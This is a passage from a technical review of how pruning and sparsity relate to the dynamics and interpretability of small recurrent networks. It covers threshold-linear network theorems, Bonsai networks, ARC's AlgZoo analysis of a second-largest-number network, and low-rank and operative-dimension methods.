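Theorems avoid the problem of failed training, but only for restricted networks. The best-developed theory concerns threshold-linear networks, which change continuously in time:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + [Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + θ]₊

The brackets set negative values to zero, and θ is a constant input. In a combinatorial threshold-linear network, or CTLN, the graph and two numbers ε and δ fix every weight:

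Wᵢⱼ = −1 + ε if the graph has an arrow from j to i

Wᵢⱼ = −1 − δ if it does not

and Wᵢᵢ = 0. The theory requires θ > 0, δ > 0 and 0 < ε < δ/(δ + 1). All units inhibit one another, and an arrow marks weaker inhibition. The model represents excitatory neurons that share a common pool of inhibition, so an arrow stands for an excitatory connection that partly cancels it. *Diverse mean-field dynamics of clustered, inhibition-stabilized Hawkes networks via combinatorial threshold-linear networks* (2025) derives the model as the limit in which inhibition acts very fast. With slow enough inhibition, the more realistic network can switch to oscillations of the whole population instead.

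One finds a fixed point by choosing a set of active units and solving the linear equations for their activities. For the solution to be a fixed point, every active unit must have positive activity and every inactive unit must receive a total input of zero or less. The fixed point is stable if all eigenvalues of −I + W, restricted to the active units, have negative real parts.

With ε = 0.25, δ = 0.5 and θ = 1, an arrow has weight −0.75 and a missing arrow has weight −1.5. In the loop 1→2→3→1, each unit receives one weight of each kind. If all three activities equal x, then x = 1 − 0.75x − 1.5x, which gives x = 0.31. Two of the eigenvalues are 0.125 ± 0.65i, so small differences between the units grow while rotating among them. No other set of active units passes both checks. Activity therefore stays bounded but has no stable fixed point, and in simulations the units peak repeatedly in the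 order 1, 2, 3.

Adding the three reverse arrows makes a clique, a set of units with arrows both ways between every pair. Every weight is now −0.75, so when the units are equally active, each has activity x = 1 − 1.5x, which gives x = 0.4. The eigenvalues are −2.5, −0.25 and −0.25, all negative, so the units settle at this equal activity. With no arrows, equal activity is unstable, and one unit rises to 1 and silences the other two.

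| Three units | Equal activity | Differences between units | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.31 | Grow at rate 0.125 | Repeating sequence |
| Clique | 0.40 | Shrink at rate 0.25 | All stay active |
| No arrows | 0.25 | Grow at rate 0.5 | One unit wins |

The graph alone distinguishes these cases because the growth rates are (δ − ε)/2, −ε and δ, and each keeps the same sign for all allowed values of ε and δ.

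### Rules for larger graphs

Curto, Geneson and Morrison (2018) proved rules of this kind for graphs of any size in *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks*, and Morrison and Curto (2018) introduce the approach for students in *Predicting neural network dynamics via graphical analysis*. One rule covers any set of units in which each unit receives the same number of arrows, d, from the others. Such a set supports a fixed point exactly when no unit outside the set receives more than d arrows from it. If the set has more than one unit and d is less than half its size, the fixed point is unstable.

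For a loop, d is 1. If a fourth unit receives arrows from two units of the loop above, its total input at the loop's fixed point is 1 − 0.31 × (0.75 + 0.75 + 1.5), or about 0.08. This is positive, so the unit switches on and the loop's fixed point disappears. If the fourth unit receives only one arrow, its input is about −0.15 and it stays silent.

In a clique, every member receives arrows from all the others, so only an outside unit that receives an arrow from every member can remove the clique's fixed point. A clique with no such unit is called target-free, and its fixed point is always stable.

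Under a third rule, a network has no stable fixed points if no two units send arrows to each other and every unit sends at least one arrow. Its activity can therefore never come to rest at a stable state.

These rules depend on where a motif sits in the graph, not just on whether it is present. *Relating network connectivity to dynamics* (Curto and Morrison, 2019) compares four five-unit networks whose units have identical in-degrees and out-degrees. One has a single repeating sequence, one has two, one has four chaotic attractors and one has three stable fixed points. The first network's graph contains two loops of three units, but one of them sends two arrows to the same outside unit and has no attractor of its own. Because networks with the same degrees can have such different attractors, knowing that a network has hubs, like those left by geometric pruning, is little help in predicting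 which attractors it has. The paper also reviews evidence against small-world measures. In one model of cortex, networks matched to the original for clustering and path length did far worse on several computational tasks.

### The same arrows with other weights

The rules need the two fixed weights. *Robust motifs of threshold-linear networks* (Curto, Langdon and Morrison, 2019) examines what happens without them, allowing any negative weights and drawing an arrow from j to i wherever Wᵢⱼ is above −1. In one example, units 1, 2 and 3 form a loop, and units 1 and 2 each send an arrow to unit 4. The loop's arrows have weight −0.81 and the missing arrows −1.25.

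If the two arrows to unit 4 have weight −0.999, that unit receives an input of −0.06 when the loop is at its fixed point, so it stays off. The network can then either cycle through units 1, 2 and 3 or settle with only unit 4 active. If the two weights rise to −0.9, the input becomes slightly positive (0.003), the loop's fixed point vanishes and the network always settles with only unit 4 active. The graph is the same in both cases, so by the rule for loops unit 4 should remove the fixed point in both, but it doesn't when the weights are −0.999.

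When every unit inhibits every other, some graphs determine which sets of units can support fixed points, whatever the weights. These robust graphs are rare, making up 13 of the 218 graphs with four units, 71 of the 9,608 with five and 722 of the 1.5 million with six. All but two of them have a single fixed point, which is stable, and activity should settle there. The exceptions are the loop of three units and the pair of units with no arrows between them.

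A simpler principle looked as if it might hold for all threshold-linear networks. Curto, Geneson and Morrison (2019), in *Stable fixed points of combinatorial threshold-linear networks*, conjectured that every stable fixed point is minimal, meaning that no smaller set of its active units supports a fixed point of its own. Geneson (2025), in *Stable non-minimal fixed points of threshold-linear networks*, refuted this with a three-unit example found using GPT-5. Its weight matrix is

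| To ↓ / from → | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | −6/5 | −4/5 |
| Unit 2 | −3/2 | 0 | −3/5 |
| Unit 3 | −1/3 | −3/2 | 0 |

With a constant input of 1, unit 2 can be active alone at 1, or all three units can be active at about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.23. Both states are stable, but the second is only weakly stable because some disturbances shrink by only 0.15% per unit of time. But small changes to the weights preserve both states, so the example does not depend on exact values. Such an example needs at least three units.

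The counterexample refutes the minimality conjecture for threshold-linear networks in general. It does not contradict the proved graph rules, because its six weights take more than two values. Drawing an arrow for each weight above −1 gives a graph with arrows both ways between units 1 and 3 and one from unit 3 to unit 2. Like the counterexample, a CTLN with that graph has a stable state with only unit 2 active, but its other stable state has only units 1 and 3 active. Its fixed point with all three units active is unstable. The same graph can therefore give a different set of memories when the weights are not limited to two values.

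A separate conjecture about CTLNs themselves held that their only stable fixed points are those of target-free cliques. Geneson's three-unit example did not affect it, but *A six-neuron counterexample to the target-free clique conjecture* (Geneson, 2026) later disproved it. For any small enough ε, with δ set to 1.16ε, a particular six-unit graph has a stable fixed point in which all six units are active, although they do not form a clique. Target-free cliques still always give stable fixed points.

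Geneson also proved that they are the only stable states whenever ε ≤ δ/(δ + n − 2), where n is the number of units. For 100 units and δ = 0.5, ε can be no more than about 0.005, so the weight of an arrow has to be about a hundred times closer to the leak of −1 than the weight of a missing arrow is. Even when the graph determines every weight except for the values of ε and δ, the complete list of stable states can depend on those values.

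### Applying this to a pruned network

We can draw firm conclusions from a mask about what a network cannot do. For example, if the mask includes every way that units interact, a unit with no route to another cannot influence it, whatever the weights. The masks of Hemmer and colleagues leave out one such influence, the average activity.

Working out what a network does usually requires knowing its weights. The CTLN rules cannot be applied directly to a pruning mask, because a missing arrow means strong inhibition in a CTLN but a weight of zero in a pruned network. A deleted connection would even count as an arrow under the rule that Curto, Langdon and Morrison use to draw them, since zero is greater than −1. Pruned networks also differ from CTLNs in that they usually contain both excitatory and inhibitory weights of many strengths, and many use tanh units.

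The theorems would apply directly to a network built with threshold-linear units, constant and equal inputs, inhibition between all pairs of units, and weights restricted to two values. Pruning an arrow would then mean setting its weight to the stronger inhibitory value instead of zero. If the inhibitory weights vary, robust graphs still determine the possible fixed points, but a researcher is unlikely to find a robust graph with interesting dynamics.

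For other networks of rectified-linear units, the fixed-point calculation still works with the actual weights. One chooses a set of active units, solves for their activities and checks the inputs to the inactive units. The stability test is different if the network runs in discrete time steps. Ten units have 1,023 possible active sets, so one can try them all. With 50 units there are about 10¹⁵, and a sparse graph can help one choose which loops and groups to try first.

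## Reading an algorithm from a sparse recurrent network

When a pruned network has only a few units, a person can work through its weights by hand and, in the best cases, write a short program that reproduces the network's output exactly. Casey Primozic, a software developer, obtained several such programs from networks trained to become sparse. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety, tried to explain recurrent networks that were not trained to become sparse and got stuck on those with 16 units.

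### Growing a sparse network

Primozic trained small recurrent networks on logic problems and pruned them into graphs called Bonsai networks. Pruning removed more than 90% of the weights from most of them. Some design choices made the graphs easier to read. A custom activation function lets one unit compute functions that a tanh or ReLU unit cannot, such as XNOR, which is true when its two inputs are equal. Every unit adds its weighted inputs and a bias, then applies the activation function. Training also sets the network's initial state, so the network needs no extra units to recognise the first time step.

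During training, a penalty pushes weights towards zero. With the settings in Primozic's code, the cost of a weight w is

P(w) = 0.1 [1 + tanh(100(|w| − 0.1))] + 0.001 |w|

and the training loss includes the average cost of the weights. A weight of 0.05 costs less than 0.0001, a weight of 0.2 costs 0.2002 and a weight of 1.5 costs 0.2015. The cost therefore depends mostly on whether a connection is present and hardly at all on how strong it is. The more usual L1 penalty, which is proportional to |w|, would charge 7.5 times as much for 1.5 as for 0.2, and Primozic's units needed large weights to represent logic gates. The first term is almost flat except near 0.1, so on its own it would barely move a weight of 0.2. The small second term pulls such a weight down until it reaches the steep part.

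At first the graphs were too tangled to read. Primozic stopped training once a network solved its task, usually within about 15 minutes. Then one run continued unattended for a few hours. Its error stayed close to zero, but the penalty, after staying flat for thousands of batches, suddenly fell as the network became much sparser. Primozic compared this to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to handle new ones. Here the network could already handle new examples, and only its sparsity improved late. Primozic's explanations for the delay, such as the optimiser's momentum, are guesses. Training also didn't always end well, so Primozic repeated it many times to find a good starting point, and the graphs are selected from those attempts.

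Pruning then took three steps. Primozic first looked for the largest cut-off below which every weight could be set to zero while the graph still gave the right answers on tens of thousands of random inputs. Quantization then rounded the remaining weights, biases and starting states as coarsely as the same test allowed, which removes no connections but makes the numbers easier to interpret. Finally, a search followed the connections backwards from the outputs and deleted every unit it did not reach.

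A network trained to repeat its previous input shows why a simple cut-off works here. Six of its 14 weights had absolute values of 0.49 or more and the other eight were below 0.0005, so any cut-off between those values gives the same mask. One unit had an incoming weight of 0.58, but the weight from it to the final output was only 0.00035. The cut-off removed that connection, and the backward search then deleted the unit.

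Two other units carried the stored bit to the output. The procedure removes weights only in order of size, so it did not test whether one of these units would be enough. The final graph is sufficient on the inputs tested, but it may still contain units that could be removed.

### Two units that count to three

Primozic trained another network to output −1, −1, 1 over and over, with no input. The obvious solution is a ring of three units, each of which copies the one before it. The network found a solution with two state units, A and B:

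A(t+1) = XNOR(A(t), B(t))

B(t+1) = NOT A(t)

output(t) = B(t)

The trained starting state is A = 1 and B = −1, where 1 means on and −1 means off. One full period runs as follows.

| Step | A | B | Output | Next A | Next B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1, because A and B differ | −1, the opposite of A |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1, because A and B are equal | 1, the opposite of A |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, because A and B are equal | −1, the opposite of A |

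After step 2 the units are back where they started. This cycle uses three of the four possible states of two on-off units. In the fourth, A is −1 and B is 1, and the rules leave both unchanged. The logic therefore has two attractors, the intended cycle and this fixed point, where the output is always 1. If a disturbance flipped B at step 1, the network would enter the fixed point and stay there. The starting state is therefore part of the algorithm, although the mask does not show it.

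### Graphs that resisted explanation

Primozic could not fully explain the network for matching brackets. It reads a string of opening and closing brackets and should output 1 when every bracket opened so far has been closed, and −1 otherwise. Every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one, and the brackets nest at most eight deep. A finite-state machine would need nine states for this task, one for each depth from 0 to 8.

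The pruned network has two state units. One is a counter that falls by 0.04 at each opening bracket and rises by 0.04 at each closing bracket. The other is an oscillator that switches between slightly positive and slightly negative at every step. The output depends on both, but Primozic was not sure why the network needs the oscillator.

One possible reason is that every bracket changes the depth by exactly one, so the depth is odd after an odd number of brackets. The oscillator marks odd and even steps, which lets the network rule out a balanced string at every odd step. At even steps, it then only has to separate a depth of 0 from a depth of 2, which are 0.08 apart on the counter, instead of 0 from 1, which are 0.04 apart. Fixing the oscillator at a constant value would test this idea. If it is right, the network should then confuse balanced strings with strings with one open bracket.

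A larger network applies one of four logic gates to two input bits and moves on to the next gate whenever a third bit is on. Its graph has two parts, and Primozic could read the one that remembers the current gate. One unit cycles through low, zero, high and zero, and another through high, high, low and low, so together they distinguish all four gates. The other part, which combines this memory with the two input bits, remained unclear. Two of its units have six inputs each, and a function of six on-off inputs has 64 cases to check, compared with four for the XNOR unit.

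Primozic also tried to train a network to imitate a miniature computer processor, but it never learned the task.

All these networks were trained with a sparsity penalty, which influenced the algorithm each one learned. They also had special units and a learned starting state. A Bonsai graph therefore describes the network it came from but gives little information about what an ordinary recurrent network would do on the same task. Researchers have also trained transformers with sparse weights to make their circuits easier to read.

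### Finding the second-largest number

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The networks that ARC studied longest receive a sequence of random numbers and must report the position of the second-largest. They use ReLU units without biases and start from zero:

h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + U x(t))

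The numbers come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0. After the last number, a readout gives each position a score, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. Training included a small amount of weight decay but no penalty on the number of connections.

| Units | Numbers in sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | How far ARC's explanation goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Complete |
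| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. Based on the trained network, ARC built a version by hand that is always right:

h₁(t+1) = ReLU(−h₁(t) + h₂(t) + x(t))

h₂(t+1) = ReLU(h₁(t) − h₂(t) − x(t))

After the first number, h₁ − h₂ equals that number. After the second, h₁ is the second number minus the first, and h₂ is the first minus the second, with negative values replaced by zero. The readout scores the first position as h₁ − h₂ and the second as h₂ − h₁. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the units end at 0 and 2, the scores are −2 and 2, and the network correctly picks the second position. All ten weights are non-zero, so the network is not sparse, but it is still easy to read.

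The trained version's weights have the same signs but slightly mismatched magnitudes. Its ReLU functions divide the plane of possible input pairs into six wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the two scores is a weighted difference of the two inputs. The mismatch can change the answer in only two of the wedges. There, the weights on the two inputs agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when the inputs are almost equal. The calculated error rate is about 1 in 13,000 (1 in 2π × 2,048), very close to the measured rate.

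### A running maximum in two units

The 432-parameter network has too many such regions to check one by one, so ARC looked for units with a recognisable role. It first put the units on a common scale. It could do this without changing the network's output because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number is cancelled out by dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Weight sizes in a ReLU network therefore partly reflect an arbitrary choice of scale, which is a problem for magnitude pruning.

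After rescaling, two of the 16 units, numbers 2 and 4, received almost nothing from the other 14. Rounded to whole numbers, their weights give

h₂(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) + h₄(t))

h₄(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − h₂(t) − h₄(t))

Let m(t) = h₂(t) + h₄(t). ReLU activities are never negative, so the first equation simply stores m(t) in unit 2. The second gives the amount by which the new number exceeds m(t), or zero if it doesn't. Adding the two equations gives

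m(t+1) = m(t) + ReLU(x(t) − m(t)) = max(m(t), x(t))

The sum of the two units is therefore the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. For the inputs 3, 1 and 5, the units go through these values:

| After input | Unit 2 (old maximum) | Unit 4 (increase) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neither unit holds the maximum at every step. Someone who recorded only unit 2 would see it lag one step behind the maximum, while unit 4 alone would look like a detector of new maxima.

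Three more units build on this pair:

h₇(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) + h₄(t) − x(t))

h₆(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) − x(t))

h₁(t+1) = ReLU(h₂(t) + h₄(t) + h₆(t) − h₇(t) − x(t))

After the numbers 3, 1 and 5, units 7, 6 and 1 are all at zero. If the next number is 2, they move to 3, 1 and 3. Adding 2 back to each gives 5, 3 and 5, which are the maximum of all four numbers, the maximum without the 5, and the maximum without the 1. Leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum to 3, so 5 is the largest number and 3 the second-largest.

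ARC extended this idea in a handmade network of 22 units that computes all ten such leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. However, the final values of these maxima are not enough to locate the second-largest number. They are the same for the sequences 5, 3, 1, 0 and 5, 1, 3, 0, although the second-largest number is in a different position in each.

### Why the other units are harder

ARC could interpret these five units because near-sparsity gave it a place to start. Units 2 and 4 depend only on each other and the input, so one can work out their activity without knowing the rest of the network. Units 6 and 7 depend only on that pair and the input, and unit 1 depends only on those four units. Units 2 and 4 could send signals to every other unit without making their own activity harder to work out.

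Most of the remaining 11 units have dense incoming connections, so the same unit-by-unit explanation does not work for them. The handmade network is of limited help because ARC could not match most of the trained units to handmade ones.

The rounding also hides errors that accumulate. If the connections that store the maximum had a strength of 0.98 instead of 1, a maximum that arrived first would shrink by about 17% over the next nine steps. This could easily change the answer when two numbers are close. ARC did not analyze the effect of these approximations, which matter more for the more complex units.

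### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC requires an explanation of a network to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, calculated from its weights. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. It does not accept an estimate made by running the network on a sample of inputs and assuming that it does equally well on the rest.

The first test compares the estimates with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. For the same amount of computation, an estimate should be at least as close to the network's true accuracy as the sampling result. The estimate for the ten-parameter network passes easily, because it takes a handful of operations and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match it. The estimate for the 32-parameter network roughly matches sampling, helped by approximate symmetries that reduce the number of cases.

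Sampling is hard to beat for the 432-parameter network, because ten thousand runs, at roughly 3,000 multiplications each, estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has issued an open challenge to match sampling on this network. ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered copies to rule out lucky guesses.

The second test, surprise accounting, measures how much an explanation depends on the particular weights. Each yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds one bit. For the ten-parameter network, ARC counted 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in four of the wedges and 22 for the close match in the other two. ARC considers an explanation complete if this total, plus any remaining surprise about the accuracy, is at most the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the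 network. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. Checking every region of a much deeper network would not, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the checks would soon require more bits than the weights contain.

This standard is stricter than what most people mean by understanding an algorithm. One could know exactly how a network finds a maximum without being able to predict how often it fails. But the stricter standard shows that an idealised account of the leave-one-out maxima is incomplete, because it does not explain why the trained network is wrong 4.7% of the time. A reader who stops at the idealised account may not notice this gap.

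### Progress since January 2026

One of the readers who soon extended the analysis of the 432-parameter network found that the recurrent input to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follows a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The fit explains 99.2% of the variance overall and about 95% in some subsets, but it does not show how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

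Martin Keane divided most of the units into three groups, called comparators, wave units and bridge units. Almost every ablation greatly reduced accuracy, so pruning could not simply remove the dense units. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that interference from the smaller numbers causes the errors.

Keane also found that the set of active ReLU units follows a fairly stable sequence after a large number arrives. Given that sequence, the remaining steps combine into a single linear operation. Its effect on the scores has only two or three important dimensions, so the computation may look much simpler in a different basis than it does in the connections between units. But the evidence for these regularities comes largely from watching the network run. To meet ARC's standard, someone would have to derive them from the weights and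 use them to estimate the network's accuracy.

ARC's own best results are instead for feedforward networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of these networks. Their method starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activities. In networks with four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the best versions had mean squared errors about 10 to 100 times smaller than those from sampling with the same amount of computation.

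The proof that the method beats sampling applies to random networks that are wide enough for their depth. The 432-parameter network is narrow and trained, and Wu and colleagues list both kinds of network as open problems. It also uses the same weights at all ten steps, whereas each layer of a random feedforward network has its own. The public estimation contest that ARC launched in 2026 is also about random feedforward networks.

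In a later overview, a researcher at ARC wrote that the organisation did not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using a network's structure to improve such estimates. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC, was more hopeful about the whole programme in *Returning to ARC* (2026), but still thought it less than 50% likely that explaining a learned behaviour is not much harder than finding it through training. Nobody appears to have met the challenge for the 432-parameter network yet.

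### When a minimal circuit appears during training

Primozic's networks solved their tasks long before they became sparse. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar delay in graph neural networks, which update a value at each node of an input graph by combining messages from the node's neighbours. Its main example was a two-layer, non-recurrent network that learned two steps of the Bellman-Ford algorithm. This algorithm finds shortest paths by repeatedly setting a node's distance to the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the length of the edge between them.

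He and colleagues scored each connection by running the network on a normal input and a corrupted one, then multiplying the change in the sending unit's activity by the gradient of the loss at the receiving unit. They built circuits from complete paths from input to output, so no circuit contained a dead end.

The fully trained network contained a circuit that used just 10 of its 18,240 connections. On its own, the circuit had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing it from the full network raised the error to about 21,871. The circuit as a whole is therefore both sufficient and necessary. Four other starting points gave circuits that worked in the same way but used different units.

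The full network performed well on new graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, when the circuit had 73 connections. The circuit shrank to 31 connections by pass 2,000 and to its final 10 by pass 3,000, as an L1 penalty continued to push weights towards zero. He and colleagues found that the extra connections were a working part of the early circuit, not a separate method that later disappeared. A network can therefore perform well before it reaches its simplest form, and the circuit at pass 3,000 would be a poor description of how the network worked at pass 1,000.

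The wait was longer in a version where nodes received no messages from themselves. A 20-connection circuit already existed at pass 10,000, but the final 17-connection circuit did not work until around pass 18,000. This version had to learn to compare a node's current distance with the best new one, which it did using the formula min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), similar to the formula used for ARC's running maximum.

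The penalty also made the circuit easier to find. In the ten-connection example, ranking connections by weight size worked as well as the more elaborate scores. In a larger, less sparse graph network trained on seven tasks, weight size did worse than the other scores on most tasks. This difference is consistent with how the Bonsai networks were trained, which had already separated the weights that mattered from those that did not.

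He and colleagues found a shortcut by reading another small circuit. They had trained a network to report both a node's distance from a starting point and whether the node was reachable. The network classified every node in the test set correctly, so test accuracy alone would not have revealed that it had no separate method for reachability. It multiplied the activity of the unit that represents distance by −0.29 and added 2.65, which made a node count as reachable whenever that activity was below about 9.

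### Small is not the same as readable

In these examples, the smaller network is sometimes harder to understand. Primozic's two-unit counter takes a truth table to explain, while a ring of three units that copy one another is easy to follow, even though both use three recurrent connections. ARC's handmade network has 22 units and the trained one has 16, but only the handmade network's units have known roles. When a network has to use few units, each unit may serve several functions, which makes it harder to describe.

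Reading the algorithm also requires knowing what each unit computes. Suppose we keep the two-unit counter's three connections but replace XNOR with NOR, which is on only when both inputs are off, and have unit B copy A instead of reversing it. If both units are initially off, the output is again −1, −1, 1. This version can't get stuck at a fixed point, because the one state outside the cycle leads back into it. The two networks therefore have the same mask and normal output but respond differently to a disturbance.

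For interpretation, the number of inputs to each unit matters more than the total number of connections. A researcher can check a unit with two inputs case by case, and can explain a group of units that receives no input from outside the group before explaining the rest. A pruning method could aim for these properties directly, for example by limiting how many inputs a unit may have or by penalising connections that enter a chosen group. Such a method might leave more connections than magnitude pruning and still produce a network that is easier to explain.

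## Computations spread over many connections

Some simple computations cannot be expressed as a sparse set of connections between units. For example, a network can store a single bit in 10,000 equally weak connections, and which of them remain after pruning then depends mostly on chance. Other methods simplify a network by finding a few important directions in its activity or by using fewer units, though the connections among those units may stay dense.

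### One variable, 10,000 connections

Suppose each weight is the product of a number for the receiving unit and a number for the sending unit, wᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ. In matrix form, W = m nᵀ. This matrix has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of the same vector m. With tanh units and no input,

xᵢ(t+1) = tanh(mᵢ κ(t)), where κ(t) = Σⱼ nⱼ xⱼ(t)

The single number κ fixes the activity of every unit at the next step, and it follows a rule of its own:

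κ(t+1) = Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(mⱼ κ(t))

If a network has 100 units, with every mⱼ equal to 1 and every nⱼ equal to 0.02, all 10,000 weights are 0.02 and the rule becomes κ(t+1) = 2 tanh κ(t). The whole network therefore stores one bit, as the single unit with a self-loop of 2 did.

A delay line is the opposite case, with few connections but high-dimensional activity. In a line of 100 units, unit 1 receives the input and each of the other units copies the one before it, so an input reaches unit 100 after 99 further steps. The units can hold any list of 100 numbers, whereas a linear network with fewer dimensions would have to represent some different lists with the same state.

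| | Rank-one memory | Delay line |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 100 | 100 |
| Recurrent connections | 10,000 | 99 |
| Numbers needed to describe the state | 1 | 100 |
| Effect of deleting one connection | One unit loses 1% of its recurrent input | No input gets past the cut |

The number of connections and the number of dimensions are therefore separate measures of complexity, and pruning reduces only the first.

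### Random thinning

The rank-one memory can be enlarged to 1,000 units with weights of 0.002 and still store its bit after each connection is deleted with a probability of 90%, provided the remaining weights are multiplied by ten. Each unit then keeps about 100 incoming connections with a total weight of about 2, give or take 0.2. Without the rescaling, the total weight drops to 0.2 and the memory fades. Noise-prune relies on the same kind of rescaling. A second random draw works equally well, although it shares only about a tenth of its connections with the first, and neither mask contains any clue to the mechanism.

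Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, worked out what random deletion does to a more general rank-one network. They drew the entries of m and n at random, with variance σ² and covariance c, and set the weights to mᵢnⱼ/N for N units. The full matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to c in a large network. If it exceeds 1, the silent state is unstable and the network can settle into either of two active states. Deleting a fraction s of the connections shrinks this eigenvalue and scatters the others, which were all zero, over a disk:

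main eigenvalue = (1 − s)c

radius of the disk = σ² √(s(1 − s)/N)

In one of their examples, σ² is 16, c is 4 and N is 1,000. Deleting 90% of the connections reduces the main eigenvalue to 0.4, too small to sustain activity, and gives the disk a radius of 0.15. Multiplying the surviving weights by ten raises these values to 4 and 1.5. The main eigenvalue is still the largest and is now big enough to sustain activity, so the network regains its two active states. The activity would become chaotic if the disk's radius exceeded the main eigenvalue. According to the formulas, that happens after rescaling only when more than about 98% of the connections are deleted, leaving fewer than about 16 per unit.

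Herbert and Ostojic also built a rank-one network that detects whether the average of a noisy signal exceeds a threshold. The 2,000-unit network worked with 90% of its connections removed. As they removed more connections, they raised the overlap between m and n to hold the main eigenvalue at 8, and the network's responses stayed the same. Without this adjustment, the threshold shifted. The computation therefore depends on the value of the main eigenvalue, which many different sets of connections can produce.

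A drawback of rescaling is that it enlarges the random disk as well as the main eigenvalue. In a conference abstract, *Unraveling the effects of different pruning rules on network dynamics*, Tripathi, Wang and Choi (2025) report that strengthening the surviving connections preserves the dynamics of low-rank networks, but in high-rank networks it preserves them less well than leaving the survivors unchanged. The delay line is an extreme case because rescaling cannot replace a missing link, and deleting 10% of the line's connections at random leaves it intact only about once in 34,000 attempts.

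Magnitude pruning gives a less random mask, but one that is easy to misread. In a rank-one network, it keeps the connections where |mᵢ| |nⱼ| exceeds a cutoff. Units with a large |mᵢ| keep many incoming connections and units with a large |nⱼ| keep many outgoing ones, so the mask has hubs whenever these values vary widely. Whether the network stores anything depends on the sum of the products mⱼnⱼ, and the mask does not record the signs of these products.

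### Removing directions instead of connections

Part of a low-rank weight matrix may have no effect. Suppose two tanh units each receive a weight of 1.5 from unit 1 and 0.5 from unit 2. Both get the same total input, so after one step they have the same activity x, and each then receives 1.5x + 0.5x = 2x. They would also receive 2x if all four weights were 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.5 weights first, even though the difference between 1.5 and 0.5 has no effect on the memory.

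More generally, a rank-one network's dynamics depend only on the part of n that lies in the directions of m and the input weights. This holds exactly for linear networks and approximately for large nonlinear ones whose weights follow certain random distributions. Discarding the rest of n gives the network's effective connectivity. This connectivity usually differs from the original in nearly every weight and is no sparser, but produces nearly the same dynamics.

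Trained networks are rarely low-rank, so Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, fit a low-rank network to the activity of the original one. The two networks have the same number of units, and each unit in the low-rank network learns to match its counterpart's activity over hundreds of trials. A rank of two was usually enough for 512-unit networks that had learned to compare two stimuli separated by a delay. They analysed a rank-one fit for a task in which a cue indicates which of two noisy signals to judge.

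The units of that second network also fell into two groups, which an account of its single dimension alone would have missed. Each cue pushed one group towards saturation, which blocked the irrelevant signal. When Valente and colleagues silenced one group, the network judged the same signal whatever the cue. Silencing the corresponding units of the original network caused the same errors.

Another approach starts from the trained weights. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 tanh units on a similar cued task and on producing sine waves of a requested frequency. They first approximated the weight matrix in the standard way, by keeping the components that account for most of the variation in the weights. In an example network for each task, matching the original performance took 88 and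 86 of the 100 components. The error also rose and fell as components were added. On one type of trial, a network with 60 components gave the correct answer, but adding the 61st made it give the wrong one, because a small change early in the trial altered the course of the activity that followed.

Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by their immediate effect on the activity. They chose more than 100 states along the network's average path through each kind of trial. At each state, they looked for the direction a whose removal from the weights,

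Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW),

would change the next state most. They then looked for further directions at right angles to it, weighted all the directions by their effects and combined them across states into one ranked list, the operative dimensions.

In this version of the method, removing a changes the next state in proportion to |aᵀWr|, where r is the vector of current unit activities. The change is largest when a points along Wr, the current recurrent input, and zero when a is perpendicular to it. The operative dimensions are therefore the main directions of the recurrent input during the task. A second version of the method removes directions from the rows of W, which determine how each unit weights the others' activity.

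| Task | Ordinary components | Operative dimensions, columns | Operative dimensions, rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the cued signal | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Producing sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

The last two columns summarise 20 networks per task. "Original performance" is a fairly loose standard, since it allows four times the full network's error. But the reduced networks also stayed close to the full network's path through its states, which is better evidence than a correct output.

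Operative dimensions found from trials with one cue worked poorly on trials with the other, but those found from trials ending in one choice worked fairly well on trials ending in the opposite choice. The network apparently uses different parts of its weight matrix for the two cues, and Krause and colleagues could not see this division in the individual weights or units.

The method depends heavily on which states are chosen. Dimensions computed from random states performed much worse, and a path averaged over trials can pass through states that no single trial reaches. Networks also needed more dimensions when the task required them to produce more sine waves at once.

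### Latent circuits

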